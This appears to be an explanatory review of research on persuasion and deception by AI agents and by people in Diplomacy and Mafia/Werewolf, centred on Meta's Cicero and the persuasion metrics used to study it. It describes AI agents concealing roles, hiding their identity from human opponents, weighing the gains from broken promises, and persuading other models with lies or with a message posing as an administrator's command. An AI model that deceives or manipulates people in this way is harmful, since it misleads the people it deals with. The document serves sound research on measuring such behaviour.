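# Persuasion and deception by AI agents and by humans in multi-player strategy games

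## The games, the agents and the kinds of comparison

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), Meta's AI agent Cicero played 24 games of the board game Diplomacy against people and won 20. But only 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people changed their moves, compared with 21.1% when people tried to persuade one another.

Diplomacy is one of several games that players win partly by talking. In chess, Go and two-player poker, one side's gain is the other's loss, so players gain nothing by talking to each other. In Diplomacy, and in party games such as Mafia and Werewolf, a player needs others to lend an army's support, for example, or to vote against somebody else. Researchers use these games to study persuasion and deception because the rules allow only a limited set of actions, so an observer can compare what a player said with what that player then did.

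### Diplomacy

In its introduction to the game, Meta compares Diplomacy to a combination of the board game Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*. Seven players each control one European power in 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 supply centres wins outright. Each winter, players with more centres than units may build new units, and players with fewer must disband some.

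A turn in spring or autumn begins with a negotiation period. Players talk in private, two at a time, about anything they like, and their agreements are not binding. Each player then writes one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its ground or move to a neighbouring region, and a fleet can carry an army across water. A unit can also support another unit's move or defence, even if that unit belongs to another player.

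Support from other units decides most fights. A unit that attacks an occupied region alone normally fails, because equal support on both sides ends in a standoff. With one supporting unit, it succeeds against a defender who has none. A player who works alone therefore makes little progress and needs help from neighbours.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Cicero's design with an example of such a bargain. Austria asks Italy, played by Cicero, to support an Austrian army from Vienna into Bohemia. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return. Austria agrees, and writes that its army in Serbia already has the order to support the Italian unit moving from Greece. Both powers gain if both keep their word. But Italy will see Austria's actual orders only when its own are final, so it can't check beforehand whether the army in Serbia has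 that order.

The seven powers start roughly equal in strength, so no player gets ahead without an ally. But only one player can reach 18 centres, so eventually one ally stands to gain more by attacking the other than by helping. The attack works best against an ally who has left a border open, so a player planning one has good reason to keep sounding friendly until orders are submitted.

Outright wins are rare. Most games end in an agreed draw or, in tournaments, on a fixed date, after which a scoring rule divides the points. In Cicero's games each player's share was proportional to the square of the number of centres held:

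score of player *i* = *c*ᵢ² / (*c*₁² + *c*₂² + … + *c*₇²)

A player with ten centres thus scores four times as much as a player with five. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3%.

### Mafia and Werewolf

Mafia, also called Werewolf, is a hidden-role game that Dimitry Davidoff devised in 1986. It has no board or armies. A secret minority, the mafia or the werewolves, must avoid being identified by the majority.

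The details vary from group to group. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used a version with ten players, two mafia and eight bystanders. During the day, all the players talk openly, in this version for two and a half minutes, and then vote one player out. Everybody learns that player's role. At night, the mafia confer among themselves and choose a bystander to kill. The bystanders win by voting out all the mafia, and the mafia win when they make up at least half of the surviving players.

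A Diplomacy player can, at least in principle, win without lying, but a mafia member who admits their role will be voted out that day. The mafia player's daytime story also has to be believable to the whole group at once, whereas a Diplomacy player can tell each of six rivals a different story in private.

### How Cicero works

Cicero combines a planning system with a language model, which writes messages by predicting what text comes next. Bakhtin and colleagues started with a model that had 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was already trained on internet text. They trained it further on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games that people had played on the website webDiplomacy. Such a model imitates both good and bad players, so the planning system supplies the strategy. During a negotiation, Cicero works through four steps and revises its plan each time it sends or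 receives a message.

**Predicting the other players.** A model trained on human games first estimates how likely each set of orders is, given the board and the conversation so far. Alone, this model is easy to fool. In one position it put the chance that England would ship an army to Norway at about 94%. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium, an agreement that nobody had made, and the model gave Belgium 85%. The planning system corrects for this by assuming that players also look after their own interests. It treats each player *i* as choosing a policy πᵢ, a set of probabilities over possible orders, so as to maximise

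*U*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected result when the others follow their policies π₋ᵢ, τᵢ is the forecast from the human games, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy differs from that forecast. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. With a large λ, the predicted player behaves as people usually do in that position after that conversation, and with a small λ, the predicted player goes for the best result. Cicero gives a promise less weight in its prediction when the sender would gain from breaking it, rather than sorting incoming messages into true and false.

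Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect in a position where Cicero, as France, has offered England a truce. When England accepts, Cicero puts the probability of an English retreat at 85% and pulls back its forces. When England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability, so it sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast to defend. In a third version, England accepts on condition that France also vacates Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

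Cicero then selects the orders that do best against the predicted orders of the other players, with a small allowance for staying consistent with its conversations. It also selects the orders it would like its conversation partner to give. For these, it considers only orders that its planning system forecasts as likely for that player and that people would be likely to discuss in such a position, where "likely" means at least a tenth as probable as the most probable option. From these candidates, Cicero picks the one with the best expected result for itself. It therefore mostly suggests moves that the recipient already has some reason to make.

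The expected results come from a model that Bakhtin and colleagues trained by having the system play against itself while keeping its play close to that of humans. In earlier work on Diplomacy without dialogue, an agent trained purely by self-play did badly in games with people because it did not play as human allies expected.

**Writing the message.** The two sets of orders, Cicero's own and the partner's, form what Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent, and the language model writes a message to match it. In the bargain over Bulgaria, the intent pairs Italy's move from Greece with Austrian support, and the model writes a message asking Austria for that support. To train the model to follow intents, the researchers used another model to label the human messages with the orders they implied. On a test set of 194 messages, 97% of the labels contained the right orders.

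Two expert players, both of whom co-wrote the paper, then judged messages for 126 positions without knowing which version of the system had written them. They found 93% of messages from the version that received the intent consistent with the plan, and rated 37% as notably high in quality. For a version that received the board but no intent, the figures were 83% and 29%. Cicero's makers call its dialogue "largely honest" because the intent contains the orders that Cicero plans at the moment of writing, but other researchers dispute that description.

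**Filtering.** Sixteen classifiers check Cicero's draft messages for nonsense, such as wrong place names or faulty counting. In the league games, they rejected 53% of the language model's drafts. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's own planned orders seem less likely. A third estimates whether a message would damage Cicero's prospects, for example by revealing to an opponent which territory it is about to attack. If the estimates for eight drafts differ enough, Cicero drops the worst three and picks at random from the rest. Simpler rules catch insults and repetitions.

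Recall and precision measure how well a program picks out lies or broken promises, and they also apply to the filter for contradictions. Recall is the share of real cases that the program flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Experts had checked 1,013 messages and found 20 that contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of those, a recall of 65%, but it also flagged 24% of the others, nearly 240 messages, so its precision was about 5%. The false alarms matter little for Cicero, since it can write another message. But a researcher who counted betrayals with a tool like this would record about 18 false ones for every real one.

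### The 2022 league test

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It played 40 games, each against six people, and met 82 different opponents. Negotiation periods lasted five minutes, and games ended after the game year 1908. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 130 a game.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. This comparison slightly overstates its advantage because the scores in a game add up to 100%, so every point Cicero took lowered the average of its six opponents. Its score was still about 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player would get. Among participants who played more than one game, it ranked in the top 10%. It came tenth of all 83 participants, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. Among the 19 participants with at least five games,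 it came second, behind a person who averaged 35.1% over eleven games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

The opponents did not know that one of the seven players was a program. The website tells its users in general terms that it takes part in AI research, but the researchers informed the participants about Cicero only after the games. They said they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass for a person, and they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without dialogue, several players had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. In the league, one player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but this did not lead the other players to detect Cicero.

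These results come from a 2022 system whose language model was small by later standards and trained for one game, so they do not show how later general-purpose language models would perform. The league score also does not separate the quality of Cicero's moves from the quality of its talk. A player with excellent moves can finish near the top even if their talk is mediocre.

### Three ways to compare agents with people

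In **mixed games**, people and agents play at the same table. This is the only one of the three designs in which a person must decide whether to act on what an agent says, so only it can measure how often agents persuade people and how often people persuade agents. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' experiment, two to four people played in each game and copies of Cicero filled the remaining places. This also makes it possible to measure how often people persuade other people and agents persuade other agents, under the same rules and in the same positions.

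The mix of humans and agents in a game affects the result. Cicero held 99 of the 168 places in those 24 games, so if all the players had been equally good, a copy of Cicero would have won about 14 of them. Its 20 wins are well above that, but less lopsided than they first appear. Results may also depend on whether people know they are playing a bot. Wongkamjan and colleagues told players beforehand that they would meet one, while players in the 2022 league were not told. A person may reject a suggestion from a suspected machine that they would have accepted from a human neighbour. The results of games with disclosure therefore reflect both that reluctance and the agent's skill, which are hard to separate afterwards.

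Some studies compare games played only by people with games played only by agents. Kao and colleagues did this for Mafia. They generated 35 games in which every player was GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and took 28 games between people from an existing collection. Another language model then read the transcripts and guessed who the mafia were. This kind of comparison can show whether agents playing with other agents hide a role better or worse than people playing with other people, as assessed by the same judge. Because no person played against an agent, it cannot show that an agent would deceive a person.

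The two sets of games also differ in how much text they contain, which may have little to do with deception. The GPT-4o games averaged 269 messages of 110 words, or roughly 30,000 words a game, while the human games averaged 73 messages of six words, or fewer than 500 words a game. If a judge does worse on one set, the amount of text may be the reason.

**AI-only games.** Games between agents are cheap to run, and researchers can repeat them hundreds of times while changing one component. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues varied the kind of messages the agents could send. This design is of little use for comparing agents with people. In Werewolf Arena, a test in which language models play Werewolf against one another, Kao and colleagues point out that each model's rating is relative to the other models and has no human reference point.

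Games played only between agents can mislead even about which agent would do better among people. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one Cicero among six simpler agents that imitated human orders and messages, and ran 280 games for each variant. The standard Cicero scored 32.0%. A version without intents or filters, whose messages were worse by the experts' standards, scored 35.5%. A version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%. The imitation agents had learned from human games to associate many friendly messages with friendly moves, so a talkative opponent could exploit them almost regardless of what it wrote. Against six copies of Cicero, the talkative version scored 15.7%, barely more than an even share of 14.3%.

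## What counts as persuading a player, and how it was measured

One player has persuaded another if the other would have moved differently without their conversation. Nobody can observe what a player would have done without it, so Wongkamjan and colleagues instead recorded each player's planned moves before the turn's negotiation began and compared them with the moves the player finally made.

### The definition

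A persuasion attempt is a message in which player *i* suggests a specific move to player *j*. Call the suggested move *m*, player *j*'s initial orders *I*ⱼ, and player *j*'s final orders *F*ⱼ. Each attempt then receives the score

Per(*I*ⱼ, *m*, *F*ⱼ) = 1 if *m* ∈ *F*ⱼ and *m* ∉ *I*ⱼ, and 0 otherwise

A persuasion attempt succeeds if the recipient's final orders include the suggested move and their initial orders did not. The persuasion success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts.

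Wongkamjan and colleagues illustrate the definition with a message in which England tells Germany that Germany can steal St Petersburg from Russia if it has a unit in Sweden, and promises to support the move there. England has a fleet in Norway, next to Sweden, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the sea between Norway, Sweden and Denmark. The suggested move *m* is "fleet Skagerrak to Sweden". Germany's initial orders would send that fleet to the North Sea. If Germany changes the order to Sweden, England has persuaded it. The table gives this outcome and three variations on it.

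| Germany's initial order for the fleet | England suggests | Germany's final order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | Sweden | 1 |
| North Sea | Sweden | North Sea | 0 |
| North Sea | Sweden | Denmark | 0 |
| Sweden | Sweden | Sweden | 0 |

Without the initial orders, the first and last rows would look the same, since in both England suggests Sweden and Germany goes there. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same research group, shows how common such matches can be. It describes 12 further games in the same format with an adviser program called Pholus, which shows a person the moves and messages that Cicero would choose in that person's place. Among novices, who had never played Diplomacy before, an average of 80% of the moves at the start of a turn already agreed with the program's advice,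 and in 46% of cases the two complete sets of moves were identical. Pholus takes into account the moves that a player has entered, which may have raised these figures. Even so, a researcher who compared only the advice with the final orders would have credited the program with much more influence than it had.

### The 24 games

Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums, including groups on Discord and Reddit, and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. People filled 69 places in the games and Cicero filled the rest, but some people played more than once, so fewer than 69 different people took part. The researchers collected no demographic information.

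A game typically ended after 14 movement turns, with ten minutes of negotiation in each. The researchers asked the players to guess which powers the program controlled. The players also marked whether they thought each message they sent or received was truthful.

In each ten-minute turn, a person received about ten messages and sent about eight, on average, while also working out the orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that the volume of messages may have overwhelmed inexperienced players early in a game, and suggest that 15-minute turns might improve the conversations. People may therefore have ignored some suggestions because they had no time to consider them. Cicero sent 20,270 of the 27,665 messages, or about 205 for each place it filled, compared with 107 for each place filled by a person.

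People played France 14 times but England only five times. Powers differ in strength and in which neighbours they need, so what a player has to ask for and can offer in return depends on the power they play. With only 24 games, these differences may not average out.

Before each negotiation period, people entered the orders they planned to give. For Cicero, the researchers took the corresponding orders from the program's planning system. The final orders for both people and Cicero came from the game. The researchers had to translate the messages into moves before they could apply the formula.

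### From messages to moves

Players rarely write in the game's notation. For example, England may tell Germany "I will support you there" without naming a unit or destination. A reader can work out from the map and the preceding sentence that England's fleet in Norway will support the German fleet's move from the Skagerrak to Sweden.

To compare such sentences with orders, Wongkamjan and colleagues used abstract meaning representation (AMR), a machine-readable form of a sentence's meaning. An AMR structure links concepts, such as "move" or "ally", to their details. In England's suggestion, the main concept is a move, and the details are the German fleet, its starting point and its destination. Sentences with different wording can have the same or nearly the same structure. The researchers added vocabulary needed for the game, including province abbreviations and verbs such as "demilitarize",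 which players use when they agree to keep units out of a region.

Trained annotators then converted 8,878 utterances, ranging from single words to several sentences, into this form. The utterances came from *Diplomacy*, a dataset of 17,289 messages from 12 games between people, which Denis Peskov and colleagues published in 2020. The annotators could see each message's sender, recipient and season and, where available, the positions on the map.

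About half of the utterances (4,412) contained no information about moves or alliances, such as "Lemme think about your idea". Of the 4,466 that did, only 598 (about 13%) contained all the details. Another 3,306 left out the type, location or nationality of a unit, and 562 were agreements that did not specify what the player was agreeing to.

The researchers used the annotated utterances to train a parser, a program that produces the AMR structure for a new message. They measured its accuracy with SMATCH, a score that compares the parser's structure with the annotator's and runs from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. They put all the messages from each game in either the training set or the test set, so no game appeared in both.

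A parser trained only on general English scored 22.8. Training on the Diplomacy material raised the score to 61.9. Adding the names of the sender and recipient raised it to 64.6, and encoding those names separately raised it to 65.4. The researchers then replaced pronouns with country names and spelled out some abbreviated province names, which raised it to 66.6.

The measure gives credit for partly correct structures, so a score of 66.6 does not mean that the parser identified the right move in two thirds of messages. Gu and colleagues used the same measure to compare a message Pholus suggested, "bounce in Galicia again?", with the one the player sent, "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" The score was only 74, although both messages make the same proposal. Conversely, a structure that is correct except for one province would score well but produce the wrong order.

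Some of the parser's mistakes did change the move. In one game, Turkey would agree to a deal only if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest. Italy replied that it would do so if it was dislodged from Serbia, but the parser extracted a promise to move to Serbia. When a reply was short, such as "Sure", the parser sometimes produced moves that nobody had mentioned.

### How accurate the detection was

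The SMATCH score measures only the parser. To test the whole procedure, from message to verdict, Wongkamjan and colleagues checked a sample of about 4,800 messages. For persuasion, precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.72. False alarms and missed cases partly cancel out in the total, so the detector would report about 89 cases of successful persuasion for every 100 that occurred. It was less precise for broken commitments.

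These figures are good enough to rule out that the detector was mostly picking up noise, but they probably rest on few cases. At the rates Wongkamjan and colleagues report, fewer than one message in 100 was a successful attempt at persuasion, so a random sample of 4,800 would contain about three dozen detected successes. With so few, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere between about 65% and 90%. This range is a rough estimate because the researchers published the underlying counts for broken commitments but not for persuasion.

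They also give one pair of figures for all messages together, but a comparison between people and Cicero depends more on whether the detector was equally accurate for both. A suggestion the detector missed counted as neither an attempt nor a success, so misses would distort the success rate only if the missed suggestions were more or less successful than the rest. But if the detector misread a message as suggesting a move the sender never had in mind, it added an attempt that would almost certainly fail. Cicero writes its messages from explicit sets of orders, while people leave much unsaid. If that made people's messages harder to parse, such errors would have lowered their success rate more than Cicero's, and the real gap would be larger than the measured one.

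Wongkamjan and colleagues also limited the detector to checking back to the previous message, so it could miss a plan that two players worked out over a long exchange, with one naming the target, the other naming the unit, and both settling the details several messages later. The researchers acknowledge that they missed some persuasion for this reason.

### Where the formula miscounts

Even a perfect parser would leave some cases in which the formula gives the wrong answer, or an answer to a different question.

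The formula overcounts persuasion when a player changes plans for reasons unrelated to the message. Suppose France warns Germany of a Russian attack, and Germany sends its fleet to Sweden to meet it. England's suggestion to move to Sweden scores 1, although Germany would have gone there anyway. If France suggested Sweden too, both senders get credit. The check on 4,800 messages could not measure the overcount, because a transcript does not show why a player changed an order.

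Researchers could estimate the overcount from how often players switch to a new move that nobody has suggested, but Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report this. There is some evidence that plans shift during a turn. In Gu and colleagues' games, the agreement between novices' moves and Pholus's advice fell by 10% between the start and the end of the turn. Players' changes of plan may not explain the whole fall, because Pholus also revised its advice whenever the player sent a message. At every turn, Gu and colleagues decided at random whether a player would receive advice on moves, messages, both or neither. Researchers could study persuasion in the same way, by delivering some suggestions at random and withholding others. The difference in the intended recipients' final orders would show how many changes the suggestions had caused.

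The formula makes the opposite error, missing real persuasion, when a message keeps a player from abandoning a plan. For example, Germany may already intend to move to Sweden but have doubts, and England's promise of support may convince it to go ahead. Without the message, Germany might have switched to the North Sea. The formula still gives 0 because the move was in Germany's initial orders.

Cicero suggests only moves that it rates as likely for the recipient, so many of its suggestions may match what the recipient already plans to do. Such suggestions can never score 1. If they still count as attempts, they lower Cicero's success rate for a reason that has little to do with how convincing its messages are, which could affect the comparison between Cicero and people. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not say whether they excluded these suggestions.

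The effect would have to be large to explain the whole gap. People's success rate with other people was about twice Cicero's. If people never made redundant suggestions, meaning moves the recipient had already planned, about 48% of Cicero's suggestions would have to be redundant for the two rates to be equal among the remaining attempts. If a fifth of people's suggestions were redundant, the figure for Cicero would have to be nearly 60%. Such a high share is possible, given how often novices' plans matched Cicero's preferred moves in the later experiment. The recorded initial orders would be enough to settle the question.

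Talking a player out of a move is harder to fit into the formula. In one of the games, Germany asked France whether they could keep Burgundy clear. Most people would say that a player who dropped a plan to enter Burgundy after such a request had been persuaded. But under the formula, persuasion succeeds only if a suggested move appears in the final orders, so the request would count only if the sender had named an alternative, such as holding in Paris. A player who is good at getting neighbours to leave a border open therefore gets little credit.

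The measure also misses **alliances built over many turns**. In another of the games, Turkey told Italy that their alliance was the strongest in the game and asked whether Italy wanted to work together. This message doesn't count as a persuasion attempt because it suggests no specific move. Yet if Italy comes to trust Turkey, it may plan moves that suit Turkey for several years of the game. The researchers recorded new initial orders each turn, so these moves would become part of the baseline. Similarly, the prospect of taking St Petersburg in England's message might shape Germany's plans for the following turn, but the formula scores only the move to Sweden.

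This undercount affects both people and Cicero, but perhaps not equally. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe Cicero's communication as more transactional than people's, and say that alliance-building distinguishes the best human players. If they are right, the formula leaves out more of what people do well than of what Cicero does well.

### Suggestions that harm the recipient

The formula also does not measure whether the recipient benefits. In the example, England has an obvious reason to prefer that the German fleet go to Sweden rather than the North Sea, where it would be just off the English coast. Sweden may be a good move for Germany too, or England may plan to withhold its support and leave the fleet stranded. The score is 1 in both cases, which is correct for a measure of influence. But a high success rate is not evidence that a player gives good advice, keeps promises or cooperates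 well.

To separate harmful proposals from useful ones, one has to estimate what each side stands to gain. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, do this with the part of Cicero that predicts a player's future results from a given set of moves. They consider proposals in which a sender *i* asks a recipient *j* to make the moves *â*ⱼ and promises to make the moves *â*ᵢ in return. The moves that the two had planned otherwise are *a*ⱼ and *a*ᵢ, and *u* is the expected result for the player in question. They then calculate three quantities:

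bait = *u*ⱼ(*â*ⱼ, *â*ᵢ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ, *â*ᵢ)

switch = *u*ⱼ(*â*ⱼ, *â*ᵢ) − *u*ⱼ(*â*ⱼ, *a*ᵢ)

edge = *u*ᵢ(*â*ⱼ, *a*ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ⱼ, *a*ᵢ)

The bait is what Germany would gain by going to Sweden rather than the North Sea if England kept its promise. The switch is what Germany would lose if it went to Sweden and England followed its own plan instead of keeping the promise. The edge is what England would gain by following that plan if Germany went to Sweden. When all three values are high, the proposal appeals to the recipient, and breaking the promise hurts the recipient and benefits the sender.

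This approach, like the persuasion formula, needs the recipient's original plan. The 2025 study used older games in which nobody had recorded such plans, so Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues drew a plausible plan from Cicero's forecast of good play. This lets researchers analyse games after the fact, but the forecast can differ a good deal from what a particular player intended, especially if the player is weak. Asking players for their plans beforehand is the better way to measure persuasion.

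### Typed plans and logged plans

In the 24 games, people typed in their initial orders, whereas Cicero's came from its internal records. Both are lists of orders, so the formula works on either, but the two may not mean quite the same thing.

Cicero's plan is close to what the definition requires. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) defines an intent as the moves that the sender and the recipient would most likely make if no further dialogue took place. The planning system selects one set of orders for Cicero, and Cicero plays the most recent set at the end of the turn. If nobody had exchanged a message after the plan was recorded, Cicero would have carried it out.

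A person's typed plan may not reflect what they actually intend to do. Some players will have thought carefully before entering it, but others may have put in something provisional, knowing they were about to talk to their neighbours for ten minutes and could change it. Many good moves in Diplomacy also depend on another player's help, so a person who has not yet asked for that help must either assume it or enter a safer move. If a player entered only placeholder orders and later adopted a sensible suggestion, they would appear to have been persuaded even though they had no real plan to give up, which would make people seem easier to persuade than they are.

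Cicero's recorded plans pose problems too. Bakhtin and colleagues had Cicero recompute its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and Brown and colleagues explain that each calculation includes at least one option drawn at random from a model of human play. A plan may therefore change even if nobody has given Cicero a reason to change it. Wongkamjan and colleagues also report more plans than expected, with 2,632 sets of initial orders from Cicero and 1,328 from people. With 14 turns a game, one set per place and turn would give only about 1,390 and 970. They do not explain the difference. If some of Cicero's plans date from after the first messages of a turn, they already reflect part of the conversation, and the formula would miss any persuasion that had happened by then.

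These differences matter when judging whether Cicero is harder to persuade than a person. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told Lee in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". Going by the success rates, Cicero did change its plans in response to suggestions less often than humans did. But this compares Cicero's logged plans with plans that humans typed, so part of the difference may come from how the researchers obtained the initial orders.

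This problem does not affect the comparison of how well Cicero and humans persuade human players. In both cases the recipient is a person who typed in a plan before the turn's negotiation, so any placeholder plans would affect suggestions from Cicero and from other people alike.

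## How often people and agents persuade each other

For the 24 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues report four success rates, one for each combination of speaker and listener:

| Speaker | Success with a person | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero made suggestions at about the same rate. Around 8% of the messages from each were persuasion attempts.

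When the listener was a person, people's success rate at persuasion was nearly double Cicero's, a difference of 10.2 percentage points. When the listener was Cicero, people's advantage was only 1.6 points.

Cicero was also harder to persuade than people were. People's success rate was 12.5 points lower with Cicero than with other people, and Cicero's was 3.9 points lower with copies of itself than with people. Part of this difference may come from how plans were recorded, since people typed theirs and Cicero's were logged. A strong player will often have a better move in mind than the one a neighbour suggests and should turn most suggestions down, so a low rate also doesn't show that a listener is ignoring good advice.

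### The counts behind the rates

Wongkamjan and colleagues give the number of messages in each direction but report persuasion in percentages. The attempts, successes and ranges in this table are therefore estimated from those figures. Attempts are the number of messages multiplied by 8%, and successes are the attempts multiplied by the success rate.

| Speaker and listener | Messages | Attempts (estimate) | Successes (estimate) | Success rate | Rough 95% range |
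|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 182 | 38 | 21.1% | 15–27% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 412 | 35 | 8.6% | 6–11% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 557 | 61 | 10.9% | 8–13% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 1,066 | 75 | 7.0% | 5–9% |

The rate for people persuading people is therefore based on about 38 successes. The true number could easily be 36 or 41, because "around 8%" is rounded.

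The ranges come from the usual formula for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives a margin of 5.9 points either way for people persuading people and 2.6 points for Cicero persuading people. The margin for the difference between them is 6.5 points, so people's advantage with human listeners could be from about 4 to 17 points. People were between 1.3 and 2.8 times as successful as Cicero. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but its size is uncertain, and "twice as persuasive" is the middle of the range.

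When Cicero was the listener, people persuaded it 1.6 points more often than its own copies did, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so there may be no difference, or Cicero may have been slightly better than people at persuading its copies. Whether the choice of speaker matters more to people than to Cicero is also less certain than the table suggests. The gap between speakers is 8.6 points larger when people are listening, with a margin of error of about 7 points, but when the gaps are measured as ratios, the difference could be due to chance.

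### Why the margins are too narrow

Attempts within a game are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. A stubborn player may turn down a dozen suggestions, while two close allies may accept nearly everything from each other. If a speaker suggests the same move in two messages, the same final order determines whether both attempts succeeded.

The games also had few human players. Each game had two to four, filling 69 places in total, so there were between 66 and 76 pairs of people who could talk to each other. Each pair exchanged about 32 messages per game, and only two or three of those were attempts at persuasion. A few close partnerships could therefore account for a good part of the 38 successes.

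Statisticians often correct for such clustering by multiplying the variance, the square of the standard error, by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the average number of attempts per game, about 8 for people persuading people and 23 for Cicero persuading people. The correlation ρ measures how similar outcomes within a game are, from 0 (no more similar than outcomes from different games) to 1 (identical). The margin on the 10.2-point gap grows from 6.5 points to 7.8 if ρ is 0.05, and to 8.9 if ρ is 0.1. The range would include zero only if ρ were above about 0.16. Nobody has published ρ for these games, so these figures show only how much clustering the result could withstand.

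This correction may be too severe because it treats the two success rates as if they came from separate sets of games, although the same people heard suggestions from both Cicero and other people. A stubborn player lowers both rates, which leaves the gap between them largely unchanged. A much better test would use the original records to compare how each person responded to the two kinds of speaker.

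Wongkamjan and colleagues show error bars of one standard deviation across the 24 games. These describe how much the games differed from one another, not how precisely the average is known. Margins of this kind also don't account for errors in the detector or cases that the definition of persuasion miscounts.

### Success per message and influence over a game

Cicero had a lower success rate at persuading people than other people did, but it sent them three times as many messages. By the estimates above, it changed about 61 human moves across the 24 games, or 2.5 per game for all the copies of Cicero together. People changed about 38, or 1.6 per game for all the people together.

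Part of this difference arises because there were more copies of Cicero than people, and people can't send messages to themselves. A fairer comparison takes one speaker and one listener over a whole game. On average, a person sent each of the other people about 16 messages, while a copy of Cicero sent each person about 26. The person changed about 0.27 of the listener's moves per game, and the copy of Cicero changed about 0.22.

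By this count, people's advantage shrinks from 94% to between 10% and 35%, depending on how many games had two, three or four people. With only 38 and 61 successes to compare, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Over a whole game, one copy of Cicero may have influenced a person about as much as another person did, but it needed more messages.

The success rate is the better measure of how convincing a suggestion is, but the total also matters when judging how much an agent affects what people do, particularly since a program can write messages much faster than a person with ten minutes to negotiate and enter orders. Whether Cicero could have gained more influence by writing even more is unknown, because people might have paid less attention to each message and the number of messages it sent them was not deliberately varied across the games.

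Cicero and other people each persuaded human players to change few moves. Together they changed about 99 across 69 seats held by people, or 1.4 per person per game. A person with just three units gives 42 orders in 14 turns, so by this measure, people gave most of their orders without being persuaded to change them that turn.

Wongkamjan and colleagues appear to contradict these totals in a footnote, where they write that people make more attempts to persuade per game because Cicero communicates more overall. But if both make attempts in about 8% of their messages, Cicero must make more attempts because it sends more messages. The published totals imply about 68 attempts per game by all the copies of Cicero combined and 25 by all the people combined, or about 16 per copy of Cicero and 9 per person.

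The footnote can be right only if people made suggestions in a much larger share of their messages than Cicero did, nearly twice the share if the comparison is per player and 2.7 times if it is per game. That would contradict the sentence the footnote is attached to. The researchers most likely swapped "humans" and "Cicero" by accident. The success rates do not depend on the footnote.

### Later studies of language models

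Three later studies of strategy games, described below, tested related abilities in general-purpose language models but did not count how often a model changed a person's planned move.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes tests in which language models tried to persuade other models in Diplomacy, with 20 trials for each method of persuasion. An attempt counted as a success if another power stopped listing the speaker as an "Enemy", even if the change was slight. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did best. Lies and sincere apologies worked markedly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A message posing as a command from the game's administrator succeeded about as often as the best arguments, honest or dishonest, but shifted allegiance more than twice as much. That trick exploits a weakness in how models handle instructions, so its success is weak evidence of how people would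 respond. A power could also change how it listed the speaker and still attack, so these results are not comparable with the four success rates.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared the style of messages from models and people, such as how often each offered reassurance. They did not test whether the models' messages changed anyone's moves.

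In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) put people and models in the same group to learn whether groups follow members who argue forcefully or members who listen and accommodate others. They first gave both a questionnaire called DecisionQE and then had them play Werewolf.

### What the questionnaire measures

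DecisionQE has 70 multiple-choice questions. The researchers adapted ten from the literature, and 12 language models wrote five each. For every question, the answer that the researchers classed as more persuasive scores close to 100 and the more compliant answer scores close to 0. The models' averages ranged from 86.0 for GLM 4 to 94.6 for Kimi K2, and each model's average changed little when it took the test again. People generally scored lower and differed more from one another. He and colleagues conclude that the people in their sample were more compliant than the models.

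The questions give reason to doubt this, because they have textbook answers. One requires naming the six basic principles of influence, and several are about the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which a persuader makes a small request before a large one. A model trained on those textbooks will answer correctly whether or not it tends to argue forcefully. People who have never heard of the technique may answer incorrectly even if they aren't compliant.

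The rule for selecting human players supports the same conclusion. Of 20 volunteers, 12 qualified by finishing the questionnaire in 700 to 1,400 seconds and scoring at least 35. If only one of the three or four options on each question earned points, random guessing would produce a score somewhat below 35. The minimum therefore makes sense as a check that people understood the questions and took them seriously, whereas in a study of compliance it would exclude the most compliant people.

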